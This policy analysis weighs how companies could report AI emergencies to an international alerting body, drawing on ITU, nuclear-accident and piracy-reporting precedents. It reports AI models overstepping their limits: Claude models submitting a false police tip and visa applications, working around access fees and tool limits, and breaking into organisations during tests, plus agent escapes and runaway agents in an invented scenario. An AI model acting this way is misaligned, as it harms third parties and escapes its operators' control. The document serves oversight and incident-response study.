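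This is real influence, especially as many study groups decide by consensus and the companies often know more about the technology than the governments do. But when there is a vote, companies don't have one. ITU's *Resolution 145* notes that the right to vote in all the organisation's conferences, assemblies and meetings is strictly limited to member states. Companies also have less access as decisions become more binding:

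| Meeting | A company that is a Sector Member | A member state |
|---|---|---|
| Study group | Proposes and drafts texts, may chair | Same, plus one vote |
| Radiocommunication Assembly, which oversees the radio study groups | Sends representatives | Sends a delegation and has one vote |
| World Radiocommunication Conference, which revises the binding Radio Regulations | Observes, without an advisory role | Negotiates and has one vote |
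| Plenipotentiary Conference, ITU's highest body | No vote | Negotiates, has one vote and elects ITU's leaders |

The entries for companies at the two radio meetings follow the 2019 admission rules, which ITU set out for the conference and, in *Admission to RA-19*, for the assembly. Only governments voted when the Plenipotentiary Conference re-elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General in November 2026, with 164 of 173 votes (Pham, 2026, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*).

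Companies get around some of these limits by sending their experts to the big conferences as part of their national delegations. ECNL recommends the same approach to civil society groups, because governments have the votes and the power to change ITU's direction. But a company in a delegation speaks for its government and has to follow its instructions. For everyday work, the Convention similarly lets a Sector Member act on behalf of the state that approved it, if the state informs ITU.

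None of these rights covers warnings. Suppose the developer in the invented case had joined the standards sector and its engineers chaired a study group on AI security. On Saturday night they could email their ITU colleagues about the agents in the hospital network, but ITU would have no duty to log the message, verify it or tell countries B and C. The developer could also propose a new standard for reporting such incidents, and the study group might discuss it at its next meeting.

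### How a satellite filing reaches ITU

Satellites are a better test than standards, because here companies urgently need ITU to do something. An operator that launches without international recognition of its frequencies has little protection if somebody else's satellite drowns out its signal. The company that builds and runs the satellite still can't file for the frequencies itself. The process has five main steps:

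1. The operator takes its plans to a national administration, such as the Federal Communications Commission in the United States or Ofcom in the United Kingdom.
2. If the administration is satisfied, it sends the technical details to ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau in Geneva.
3. The Bureau examines the filing and publishes it. Where the system needs coordination with others, their governments have four months to object that it would interfere with their own.
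4. The governments concerned negotiate. Operators often settle the technical details with each other, but an agreement between them counts at ITU only if their administrations accept it.
5. The administration notifies the final frequencies to the Bureau, which checks them and records them in an international register. The operator generally has seven years from the start of the process to bring the frequencies into use.

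The company does most of the engineering and pays most of the costs, and the government signs. This works well enough when the process can take years. It also lets other states hold the government responsible, because the ITU Constitution requires governments to make the operators they authorise follow the rules. An AI alerting body would also want governments to be responsible for their companies, but it could not wait for a procedure this slow.

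### Complaints about interference

Radio interference is closer to an emergency. When a transmitter in one country disrupts a service in another, the affected operator may know within seconds. Under the Radio Regulations, the complaint still goes from government to government.

A complaint can pass through three national administrations. If a ground station in country X can't receive a satellite registered by country Y because of a transmitter in country Z, the station's operator complains to X's administration, which informs Y's. Y's administration then takes the matter up with Z's. Z must acknowledge the complaint as soon as possible by the quickest means available, but doing so doesn't mean accepting responsibility. If the interference continues, Y can send a formal report of an infringement. It can also ask the Radiocommunication Bureau to help find the source and seek Z's cooperation.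 The Bureau can then bring the case to the Radio Regulations Board, a small group of elected experts, which can make recommendations but can't fine anyone.

If the interference affects a safety service, such as one that protects aircraft or ships, the rules speed up the process by letting X contact Z directly without going through Y. Z must then investigate promptly and take any necessary action. Governments also undertake to act immediately once they learn of harmful interference on distress and safety frequencies.

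So when safety is at stake, the chain has one fewer government, but the company still can't trigger the official procedure itself. An airline or satellite operator can telephone the people responsible for the transmitter, and in practice engineers often do. A call may fix the problem faster than any complaint, but it doesn't oblige country Z to do anything.

Even the government's complaint may not achieve much. From 2009, somebody jammed Persian-language broadcasts carried by Eutelsat, a satellite operator based in Paris. France complained to ITU, and in March 2010 the Radio Regulations Board urged Iran to stop the interference. Jamming from Iran continued in later years. Eutelsat had the technical evidence and France had the standing to complain, but neither could make Iran comply. An alerting body should expect similar trouble if a government is behind an attack by AI agents.

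### Distress calls need nobody's permission

Distress calls are the one exception. A ship's captain sends a mayday without first asking the government whose flag the ship flies, and Article 46 of the ITU Constitution obliges radio stations to accept distress calls with absolute priority "regardless of their origin", reply to them and immediately take whatever action is required.

This is the strongest support for direct reporting in ITU's rules, and it goes further than WHO's rule on unofficial reports by requiring the recipient to answer. An AI treaty could likewise require the alerting body to accept, acknowledge and act on any alert of a defined kind.

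The analogy has limits. A mayday goes to nearby ships and coastal stations, not to ITU's headquarters. The sender is usually in danger and has every reason to call, whereas a developer would be reporting on itself. Distress calls also contain little that a government would want to keep secret.

In Article 47, states agree to prevent false or deceptive distress signals and to cooperate in locating the stations that send them. A duty to listen probably needs a rule like this, because a few hoaxes could otherwise discredit the channel.

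Member states also reserve the right, under Article 34 of the Constitution, to cut off private telecommunications that appear dangerous to national security, in accordance with their own laws. A government could try to invoke this article to stop a company's alert, but in practice stopping one email is difficult, and threatening the company would be easier.

### Tonga and the choice of a convenient state

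A government can file for a satellite even if another government knows the satellite's owner better. In the late 1980s Tonga, a Pacific kingdom with about 100,000 people and no satellites, filed claims to 16 positions in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. An American entrepreneur had suggested it. Intelsat, then the dominant international satellite organisation, objected that Tonga wanted to profit from positions it did not need. Tonga gave up many of the claims but kept several valuable ones, and a company, Tongasat, rented positions to foreign operators.

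Other companies have since found governments willing to file for them. In 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites linked to E-Space, a start-up founded by the American entrepreneur Greg Wyler. In 2023 Tonga reportedly filed on behalf of SpaceX for a network of nearly 30,000 satellites.

There can be honest reasons for a company to file through a particular state, such as a faster regulator or a real wish to build a local space industry. Still, the requirement for a state's signature is weaker than it looks when the company can choose which state signs. That state may also lack the staff to check what it signs.

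An AI company might do the same if a treaty let it choose which government forwards its alerts. A developer eager to warn other countries could register with a government that forwards everything within minutes, which would make home-state routing close to direct reporting. A developer that preferred silence could choose a government that does not process alerts on weekends. The second case seems the greater danger, because a company with a runaway agent may not want its alert to arrive, whereas a satellite operator always wants its filing to.

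A state chosen for convenience would also struggle to verify alerts. If the developer in country A sent its alert through Tonga, Tonga could forward the text but couldn't order the company to produce its logs. The better rule would make the state with real authority over the company responsible for forwarding alerts, while letting affected states and the cloud provider's government raise the alarm too.

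### Kaspersky, Flame and the warning of 2012

ITU once came much closer to being an alerting body than its treaties suggest. In 2008 it partnered with the International Multilateral Partnership Against Cyber Threats (IMPACT), based in Cyberjaya, Malaysia. IMPACT ran a response centre that collected information on cyber threats, partly from security companies, and offered warnings and technical help to participating governments. By 2012 more than 140 countries had joined.

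That April, malicious software wiped data from computers at Iran's oil ministry. ITU asked Kaspersky, a Russian security company, to investigate. While looking for the program responsible, Kaspersky's researchers found a different and far more elaborate one, which they called Flame. It could copy files, take screenshots and switch on a computer's microphone to record conversations, and it had infected computers mainly in the Middle East. Kaspersky announced the discovery on 28 May 2012. ITU then prepared a warning to its member states through the partnership, and its cybersecurity coordinator, Marco Obiso, called it the most serious cyber warning ITU had ever issued.

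A few weeks later, the *Washington Post* reported that the United States and Israel had developed Flame together. If that is right, a warning that needed those governments' approval would probably never have gone out. Kaspersky is not known to have needed the Russian government's permission either. The case is a good argument for an international body that companies can report to directly.

But Kaspersky, like most of WHO's unofficial sources, was an observer and not a company reporting on itself. It was also working at ITU's request, as an expert consultant with no right of its own to issue a warning. The warning came after Flame had been spying on people for at least two years, which would be too slow to help the hospital in country B. And Kaspersky had already published its findings, so governments could learn of the threat from the news without ITU.

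The warning also depended on a voluntary partnership. No treaty specified when ITU should issue such a warning, required companies to supply data or obliged governments to respond.

The arrangement with IMPACT appears to have lapsed later in the 2010s. ITU continued its other cybersecurity work, including helping countries set up national computer emergency teams and running exercises in which those teams practise together. Neither partner is known to have published a full explanation of how the arrangement ended, so it is hard to tell whether the cause was money, politics or lack of use. The main lesson for an AI alerting body is that a channel that depends on a host country's enthusiasm and a memorandum between two organisations can disappear without any government voting against it.

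### ITU's work on AI in 2026

ITU has not tried to revive this role for AI. Its *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* discusses incident reporting but attributes the work to governments, standards organisations and the OECD. The Secretary-General's 2026 account to ITU's governing council, *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*, groups ITU's AI activities under skills, solutions and knowledge, and standards and policy, with no heading for emergency response.

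Companies did gain a more prominent role in July, when ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission in Geneva. Bogdan-Martin presented it alongside Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the commission has more than 40 members, including heads of state, UN leaders and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE. It is supposed to expand access to AI, build trust and narrow digital divides. It has no regulatory powers, and the American and Chinese governments are not members.

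An executive on the commission can talk to presidents, an opportunity no study group offers. But this access is for lobbying and planning, and the commission has no procedure for handling an incident. If Amazon's cloud division saw runaway agents on its machines, its seat on the commission would give it useful contacts but no official way to report the incident.

Critics have mostly objected to who is missing from the commission. In ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026), more than 45 organisations and experts ask for strong representation of civil society and academia, arguing that states and companies alone should not shape AI governance. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, who signed the letter, told Stokel-Walker that groups working with vulnerable people are often the first to hear from people harmed by AI. The criticism is fair, and it would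 be more serious for an alerting body, because outsiders exposed the German wiki and RubyGems incidents.

ITU's standards work may eventually be more useful in an emergency than the commission. At the same summit, ITU launched a group on verifying the identity of AI agents, backed by companies including Huawei and Thales and by the French and South Korean governments. With a common way to identify agents, Hugging Face might have learned sooner whose model was attacking it. But agents that have escaped their developer's control can't be relied on to carry the right label.

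### The Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha

The Plenipotentiary Conference, which meets every four years, could have changed what companies may do or what ITU does about AI when it met in Doha in November 2026. Representatives of 179 states attended and 158 signed its Final Acts, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

The United States wanted to narrow ITU's role. ITU's existing resolution on AI dates from 2022 and grew partly out of an American and Canadian proposal. Before the conference, the consultant Anthony Rutkowski wrote in a CircleID opinion article, *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, that the United States now proposed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the resolution, delete references to shared concerns, and prohibit ITU work that supports AI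 governance, regulation or ethics. That ban could have stopped ITU from hosting an alert channel if governments read "governance" broadly.

The proposal probably failed in its full form. No report of the outcome mentions a new right for companies to notify ITU of AI incidents. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) reports that governments agreed to expand ITU's AI work, and CircleID lists AI standards for security and interoperability among the agreed priorities. But the adopted wording was not public when the conference closed, because ITU restricted the provisional Final Acts to authorised users.

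The United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) also asked states to leave unchanged all of the Constitution and Convention, the treaties that govern membership, arguing that governments can adjust ITU's policies more efficiently through resolutions. That argument could help supporters of an alert channel, because a resolution could probably set up a staffed inbox for AI alerts without amending either treaty. But a resolution could hardly override a national law that forbids a company to use the inbox.

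OpenAI did not need membership to contact a UN body about an incident. Arete News reports that the company notified UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, of activity that had targeted the agency's system more than 16,000 times. UNCTAD responded by calling for mandatory reporting. However, UNCTAD received the notice as a victim of the activity, and it has no mandate to pass such warnings on to others.

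### Giving consent before the emergency

The ITU's record supports letting AI companies join an alerting body, help write its technical standards and work beside governments, provided their home states agree. It doesn't support letting a company trigger an official alert between states on its own. Governments have kept that power even in satellite matters, although satellite operators know their own systems far better than any ministry does.

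The more useful precedent is that the shortcut in Article 19 lets a government authorise companies in advance to apply directly, without approving each application. An AI treaty could do the same for alerts. Country A would notify the alerting body that certain developers and cloud providers may report specified emergencies directly, so a company with an emergency on Saturday night wouldn't have to find an official to approve its report.

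The home state would still have made the decision, so governments that insist on consent should find the arrangement easier to accept. The state could later withdraw its authorisation, so the treaty would need a notice period long enough to prevent a withdrawal from taking effect during an incident. The six months that the ITU requires before a state can end a company's membership would be more than enough. The main weakness is that a government could decline to authorise any companies, which would then have to ask its permission to report.

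## How much time each route takes

If country A authorised warnings in advance, the developer's warning would reach the hospital in country B sooner. The time saved would depend on how long an official would have taken to approve the warning, and several other delays would stay the same.

### Adding up the delays

A warning can lose time in five places:

- *Detection* (D) lasts from the start of the incident until somebody at the company realises that its system is responsible.
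- The *company's decision* (C) is the time that engineers, lawyers and executives take to agree on an alert and send it.
- *Government review* (G) lasts from the home state's receipt of the alert until it forwards the alert to the alerting body.
- *Checking* (V) is the alerting body's own verification.
- *Release* (R) lasts from the end of the check until somebody in an affected state who can act on the warning has read it.

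The total for each route is then:

- Direct reporting: D + C + V + R
- Home-state routing: D + C + G + V + R
- Parallel notification with a hold of length H: D + C + (H or V, whichever is longer) + R

The third sum applies if the alerting body does its check during the hold. If the body has to wait until the hold ends, the middle term becomes H + V.

The first two sums differ only by G, so direct reporting saves only the time the home government would have spent on its review. The real saving might be slightly smaller, because the alerting body could have less to check if a government has already examined the alert closely.

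### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the engineers discover the runaway agents at 10 p.m. on Saturday. The company takes 12 hours to decide, government review takes 48 and the alerting body's check takes 6. To keep the sums simple, release takes no time.

| Route | Hours after detection | Total | Warning arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reporting | 12 + 6 | 18 | Sunday, 4 p.m. |
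| Parallel notification, 24-hour hold, check during the hold | 12 + 24 | 36 | Monday, 10 a.m. |
| Parallel notification, 24-hour hold, check after the hold | 12 + 24 + 6 | 42 | Monday, 4 p.m. |
| Direct reporting, with a 24-hour wait for the home state's reply | 12 + 6 + 24 | 42 | Monday, 4 p.m. |
| Home-state routing | 12 + 48 + 6 | 66 | Tuesday, 4 p.m. |

Reporting directly to an international body is two days faster than reporting through the home government if the body can act on its own check of the report. If it must first ask the home government to confirm the report, as WHO must with unofficial reports of outbreaks, a 24-hour wait would cut that advantage to one day, and a 48-hour wait would eliminate it. Governments often miss WHO's 24-hour deadline, so the body would need permission to act without a reply.

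The body could save six hours by asking the government as soon as the alert arrives and doing its own check while it waits. Direct reporting would then take 36 hours, the same as parallel notification with a 24-hour hold. The difference for the hospital would be what happens if the government hasn't replied after 24 hours. A hold with a fixed limit would expire, but a request for confirmation might remain open.

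Home-state routing can also be much faster than in the table. If officials needed only one hour, the total would be 19 hours, and direct reporting would hardly be worth a diplomatic dispute. A 48-hour review would add less delay if the company telephoned its government immediately and the review ran alongside the company's own deliberations, for a total of 54 hours. The case for direct reporting therefore depends heavily on how slow governments are, and no government is known to have published how long it takes to clear an AI alert for release abroad.

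### Anthropic's October disclosure

The example starts at detection, but in most of the AI incidents of 2026 with published dates, the longest delay came earlier.

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of behaviour in its Claude models. The models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around tokens or fees that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It briefed the White House on those involving government websites and notified each agency.

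The best-documented case is a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. On 18 July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on random webpages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected the episode in late September. It told the police department on 7 October.

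In another case, a Claude model submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August, but the department didn't learn of this until 8 October. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the department processed none of them. Hoefer explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but found the real one when the copy failed to load.

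Anthropic had moved faster in July, after finding that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the dates.

| Incident | From event to detection | From detection to first notice |
|---|---|---|
| False police tip, July | About ten weeks | One to two weeks |
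| Visa applications, May and August | Three weeks to five months | One to two weeks |
| Break-ins during tests, the earliest in April | Three to four months for the earliest | Three days |

Anthropic contacted the Philadelphia police 81 days after the tip. No government had to approve the message, and it went straight to the affected organisation, a more direct route than an alerting body. A 48-hour government review would have extended the delay to 83 days. A stricter legal deadline wouldn't have helped much, since it would have started only at detection.

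These cases probably overstate how long detection would take in an emergency. A tip in a spam folder harms nobody, and nobody has a reason to look for its source, but a hospital that has lost its computers will raise the alarm within minutes. Still, the developer won't learn from the alarm alone that its own system is responsible, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

A company can also miss an incident while looking for one. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs in July but did not find a break-in from January, because its search missed a set of transcripts. It found the case in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

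### How one alert speeds up the next

A quick warning about one incident can also help other developers detect their own sooner, a benefit that the sums leave out. Anthropic began its July review on the 23rd because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack two days earlier. By 24 July it had found three incidents that it had overlooked for up to four months, and two of the victims hadn't noticed them either. An alerting body therefore has good reason to warn other developers as well as affected states.

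Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review. It found all three incidents on a Friday and contacted the organisations on Monday, three days later, but couldn't immediately reach one of them. An alerting body with a current list of national contact points might have found the right person sooner, so it could save time on release as well as on government review.

Other companies have taken much longer to decide. OpenAI has apologised for taking a month to warn Australia. Fischer and Presta report that it admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. An alerting body would need to prevent companies from confusing an alert with a report in this way. Fischer and Presta add that Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside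 laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

Direct reporting might slow a company's decision to report. A lawyer may approve a confidential call to a familiar agency in an hour but want a day to review a message that could reach 190 governments. If the company in the invented example needed 60 hours instead of 12 to approve a direct alert, the two routes would take equally long.

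### Chernobyl and the slow government

At Chernobyl, by contrast, the government caused most of the delay. The reactor, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. The plant's staff knew at once that the accident was serious, though they and their superiors took hours to accept that the reactor was destroyed. On the afternoon of 27 April, the authorities began to evacuate the nearby town of Pripyat, but they still had not told any other country about the accident.

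On the morning of 28 April 1986, a worker at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres from Chernobyl, set off a radiation alarm. The staff first suspected a leak from their own reactor. When measurements elsewhere in Sweden and the direction of the wind pointed to the Soviet Union, Swedish diplomats asked officials in Moscow whether there had been an accident, but got no confirmation. At about 9 p.m. Moscow time, Soviet television broadcast a short statement about the accident.

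The announcement came about 68 hours after the explosion and 12 hours after the Swedish alarm. The 68 hours are, by coincidence, close to the 66 hours for home-state routing in the invented example. Almost all of that time was government delay, which might have lasted longer if Sweden hadn't detected the radiation.

Chernobyl is strong evidence that a government can withhold a warning from other countries while acting on the same information at home. It's much weaker evidence that the plant's operator would have warned them sooner, because the operator was part of the Soviet state. A manager who called the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would have defied both his employer and his government. AI companies in the United States are more independent of their government, although a developer that depends on government contracts might also hesitate to report directly to an international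 body.

Sweden could also measure the radiation that drifted across its border and work out roughly where it came from. The hospital in country B might have no comparable way to trace the agents to their developer.

### What the Early Notification Convention requires

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it took effect a month later. It now has 136 parties, including WHO and three other international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

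The treaty places the duty to warn on the state and not on the company that runs the plant. Its text, in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), covers accidents at facilities under a state's jurisdiction or control, including private ones. The duty applies if radioactive material has escaped or is likely to, and if the release has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety. The steps are as follows:

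1. The state notifies the IAEA and the states that are or may be physically affected "forthwith". It can contact those states itself or go through the IAEA.
2. The first notice gives the nature and time of the accident and, where appropriate, its exact location.
3. The IAEA forthwith informs the treaty's parties, its own member states, other states that may be affected and relevant international organisations.
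4. The state promptly sends whatever it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and the protective measures, and adds to this as the emergency develops.

Like WHO's rules for governments, this treaty routes reports through the home state, which must forward the warning. Three of its features would suit AI. The duty begins when harm is likely, whereas the American state laws mostly apply only after actual harm. The home state may give an "assumed" cause, so an unfinished investigation doesn't excuse silence. And the treaty doesn't require the IAEA to check a notification before passing it on, so V, in the notation used above, is close to zero.

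Skipping the check makes sense for nuclear accidents, because a government gains little by inventing one on its own territory. An AI alerting body could do much the same when a government admits that a domestic company's AI agents have escaped. It would need to be more careful when a government accuses a foreign company.

The treaty's main weakness is that it requires notice "forthwith" but, unlike WHO's rules, sets no limit in hours. A state must also judge for itself whether a release might matter abroad. If the treaty had existed in April 1986, Soviet officials could have claimed for a day or two that they expected the radiation to stay within the country. Reporting accidents outside the treaty's definition is optional.

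The treaty also gives little help to a country in Sweden's position. It requires a state that has already sent detailed information to answer an affected state's questions promptly, as far as reasonably practicable, but it has no separate procedure for a country that detects radiation and gets no answer. That country could claim a breach and start the dispute process, but either side may have to wait up to a year before taking the case to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, and states can opt out of both.

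The treaty also sets no deadline for a plant operator to tell its own government, leaving that to national law. An AI treaty modeled on it would therefore cover government review and release, but not detection or the company's decision, the two stages that caused most of the delay in Anthropic's cases. The treaty's most useful rule may be that every state's contact point and the IAEA's own must be available continuously, because a government with nobody on duty can lose a weekend before its review starts.

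### Two places to report a pirate attack

In shipping, a private reporting centre and a governmental one cover some of the same waters, which allows a rare comparison. The International Maritime Bureau (IMB), part of the International Chamber of Commerce, has run a Piracy Reporting Centre in Kuala Lumpur since 1992. Shipping interests, especially insurers, fund it. Kumar explains in *What is IMB Or International Maritime Bureau's?* that the centre aims to be the captain's first point of contact for an attack, an attempted attack or even suspicious movements.

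Asian governments set up the alternative, the Regional Cooperation Agreement on Combating Piracy and Armed Robbery against Ships in Asia (ReCAAP), whose information centre opened in Singapore in 2006. *Global's BMP*, MSCIO's guide for shipping, describes the reporting chain. The captain tells the nearest coastal state, whose national contact point shares verified information with the centre and the other contact points at any hour. The centre then issues a warning if needed. The contact points file a first incident report and can follow it with "amplifying" reports, according to the centre's *ED Report 2025*, so governments can send the basic facts before they have the rest.

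The ReCAAP route has one more government step than the IMB's, which should make its international warnings slower, but it may well be faster for the ship. In many of the incidents in ReCAAP ISC's *Annual Report 2025*, the captain contacted Singapore's vessel traffic service, which warned nearby ships by radio, while officials notified the navy and coast guard and passed the information to Indonesia. In one case, the coast guard saw a small boat following a container ship at night and had the traffic service alert the crew before they had reported any danger, though robbers with knives still got aboard.

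Other reports took longer. Thieves stripped equipment from a barge on 21 April 2025, and Singapore's coast guard heard about it on 29 April. The crew discovered the theft during a routine inspection, so part of those eight days may have passed before anyone knew there was something to report. A delay also matters less when equipment is missing than when armed men are on board.

ReCAAP counted 132 incidents in Asia in 2025, up from 107 the year before, and ReCAAP ISC's website now lists 133. Two of the 132 were piracy in the legal sense, which happens on the high seas, and the other 130 were armed robberies in waters under a state's jurisdiction. The IMB's annual total isn't comparable because it covers the whole world. The two centres' counts differ even for the busiest waters. In 2024 the IMB recorded 43 incidents in the Singapore Strait, while ReCAAP recorded 62 in the Straits of Malacca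 and Singapore. ReCAAP's area is somewhat larger, which may explain part of the gap. Captains near Singapore may also prefer to report only to the authorities who can send a patrol boat, and not to the IMB's centre in Kuala Lumpur.

The centres also disagree about how to treat petty theft. ReCAAP sorts actual incidents into four categories by severity. In 2025, 67 of the 127 incidents were in the mildest category, with unarmed intruders and no injuries, and none were in the worst, which covers kidnappings and hijackings. RSIS's *Piracy Monitoring Wars* (2015), a commentary by the former Australian naval commodore Sam Bateman, criticised the IMB for counting a theft from an anchored ship as equal to a hijacking, which he thought exaggerated the threat. Some people in the shipping industry complained that ReCAAP was playing the threat down, and ReCAAP's director answered them in an open letter.

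Shipowners and insurers wanted more patrols at public expense, and coastal governments wanted to look safe, so both sides had a motive to skew the count. AI companies and their home governments would probably not be opposed in this way, since both might prefer a low count, but an alerting body would still need a severity scale that neither controls.

The two systems do not provide a controlled comparison. Their data overlap because ReCAAP also takes in reports from the IMB and the media and verifies them through its contact points, as the maritime security scholar Christian Bueger points out. The reports come from victims who want help, as distress calls do, rather than from companies reporting on themselves. The first government in ReCAAP's chain is also normally the nearest coastal state, not the state where the shipping company is based, so the comparison provides little evidence of how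 a home state would treat a report that embarrasses one of its own firms.

The published counts also don't show which system is faster. Shipping companies have worried about this for years, and in 2018 officials and industry representatives met in Singapore to discuss whether a single reporting centre would produce quicker reports, according to Baird Maritime's *Towards a single piracy reporting centre?*. To compare the two systems, researchers would need to know when each centre received a report and when it warned other ships, but neither centre is known to publish both times for every incident. An AI alerting body could record both from its first day, along with the times of detection and of any government review, with very little extra work.

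## Checking what a company says

The invented timetable gave the alerting body six hours to check the developer's alert. In that time, its staff would have to confirm that the developer had sent it and that the engineers had correctly understood what their agents were doing. If the alert came through the home government, the staff would also have to consider whether officials had changed the text.

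### How an alert can mislead

Honest error is probably the most common problem, because companies send alerts before they have all the facts. When Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models on 30 July 2026, it described them as closer to operational failures. It thought Claude had attacked real targets because Claude mistook them for part of a simulation. Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Its researchers now thought the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. Anthropic regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements, and said its wish to disclose quickly had limited the early analysis.

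That mistake would have done little damage in an alert, because it concerned the models' reasons and not the identity of the victims.

A company may also leave things out to limit its liability. Its lawyers might cut an admission that an engineer noticed odd behaviour in May, which a regulator would want to know but the hospital doesn't need. It would be much worse if they cut, because nobody could prove it yet, a list of other systems the agents may have reached.

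A company is less likely to exaggerate when it reports its own failure, but a frightening incident makes its model look powerful, and a company that wants stricter rules may welcome an example. The alerting body should be more sceptical when a company accuses a rival. The accuser would benefit if the rival had to switch off its agents for a weekend, and it may be guessing. Hugging Face would have been guessing if it had named a developer when it first disclosed the July attack.

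Finally, the sender may be an impostor. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. American share prices fell sharply for a few minutes. In an AI emergency, the impostor could be one of the runaway agents, writing from a genuine company address to say that the problem is over.

A government that forwards the alert can distort it in other ways. Officials may tone it down to protect a national champion, or remove details of a software flaw that an intelligence agency wants to keep using. They may play up a foreign connection to embarrass a rival state. A tired official may also summarise a technical message badly. A treaty could limit the damage by requiring the government to forward the company's own words and put its own comments in a separate note.

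### Checking an alert step by step

An alerting body could take most of the steps below without any legal powers, provided that people cooperate.

| Step | What the body could do alone | What needs a government's legal powers |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticate the sender | Call back on a number registered in advance | Usually nothing |
| Preserve logs | Ask the developer and cloud provider to keep them | Order them to keep the logs |
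| Seek a second source | Ask victims, cloud providers, other developers and security firms | Compel someone to hand over confidential data |
| Question the company | Put questions and compare the answers with other evidence | Demand answers, inspect systems and punish lies |
| State a confidence level | All of it | Nothing |
| Decide what to release | All of it, if the treaty doesn't require a state's consent | Declassify secret information |

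Authenticating an alert should take minutes if the body has prepared for it. Each developer would register its duty officers' names and telephone numbers. The body's staff would call one of those numbers and ignore any number in the message. Because AI can now imitate voices, the officer should also confirm the alert with a code or a physical security key kept off the company's network, where AI agents can't read it.

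The *logs* come next because they can disappear quickly. Engineers trying to stop the agents will want to shut down the rented machines, which may erase anything held in their memory. In the United States, a government agency can require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and then for another 90, without a court order, while an alerting body could only ask. Countries that have joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime can also request urgent preservation from one another through 24-hour contact points. If countries B and D were both members, B could use this network to ask D to preserve the cloud provider's records while the alerting body was still reviewing the alert.

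The developer could send a *hash* of its logs with the alert. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. The body could store the hash without seeing any confidential data, then use it months later to check that the logs haven't been changed. A match wouldn't show that the original logs were complete.

The body could look for a second source, starting with the hospital, which can confirm the break-in but probably not where it came from. WHO must consult the state concerned before acting on an unofficial report, but an AI treaty could let the body accept confirmation from a victim or a cloud provider instead.

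It helps to question the company after hearing from somebody else, because the staff will then know some of the answers. If the hospital says that the intrusion began on Thursday and the developer says Saturday, one of them has missed something. But the developer could refuse to explain the difference. The EU's AI Office can threaten a fine to get answers, but an alerting body would have to ask the home government to apply such pressure. That government would therefore have some influence over the check even if companies reported directly to the body.

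The body should then state its confidence in each claim separately, because a single label such as "moderate confidence" would hide the differences between them. By Sunday morning it might be nearly certain that someone has broken into the hospital's systems, fairly confident that the developer's agents did it, and unable to say how many other systems they have reached.

The staff can also choose which details to release. Other hospitals don't need the developer's name on Sunday morning, and details of an unpatched flaw could help other attackers. In a real emergency, the staff would take several of these steps at once and send a correction if a later step changed their assessment.

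### What a cloud provider can see

The cloud provider in country D may be the best second source for the developer's alert, since the agents run on its machines. It can observe a lot from outside the developer's software:

| Type of evidence | What the provider can usually see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Who opened the account, who pays and where users sign in from | Whether a person or an agent is using a valid login |
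| Computing use | How many machines are running, of what type and since when | What task the model is working on |
| Network traffic | Which addresses the machines contact, when, and how much data moves | The contents of encrypted messages |

So the provider could confirm that the developer's machines sent a burst of traffic to the hospital at 8 p.m. on Saturday. It probably couldn't tell whether the traffic was an attack or a routine software delivery, or what the agents were trying to do. A provider that also runs AI models for its customers may keep some of the prompts and answers, so it could say more.

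Justin Philip Flores, in a reader's comment under CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, describes how a cloud firewall at the Chinese company Alibaba detected an escape by the company's ROME agent. The team training the agent at first assumed it was an ordinary security incident. They traced the activity to their agent only after matching the firewall's timestamps with their training records. Neither set of records would have been enough on its own, because the firewall recorded suspicious connections but not their cause, and the training records presumably didn't stand out until someone knew which moments to look at.

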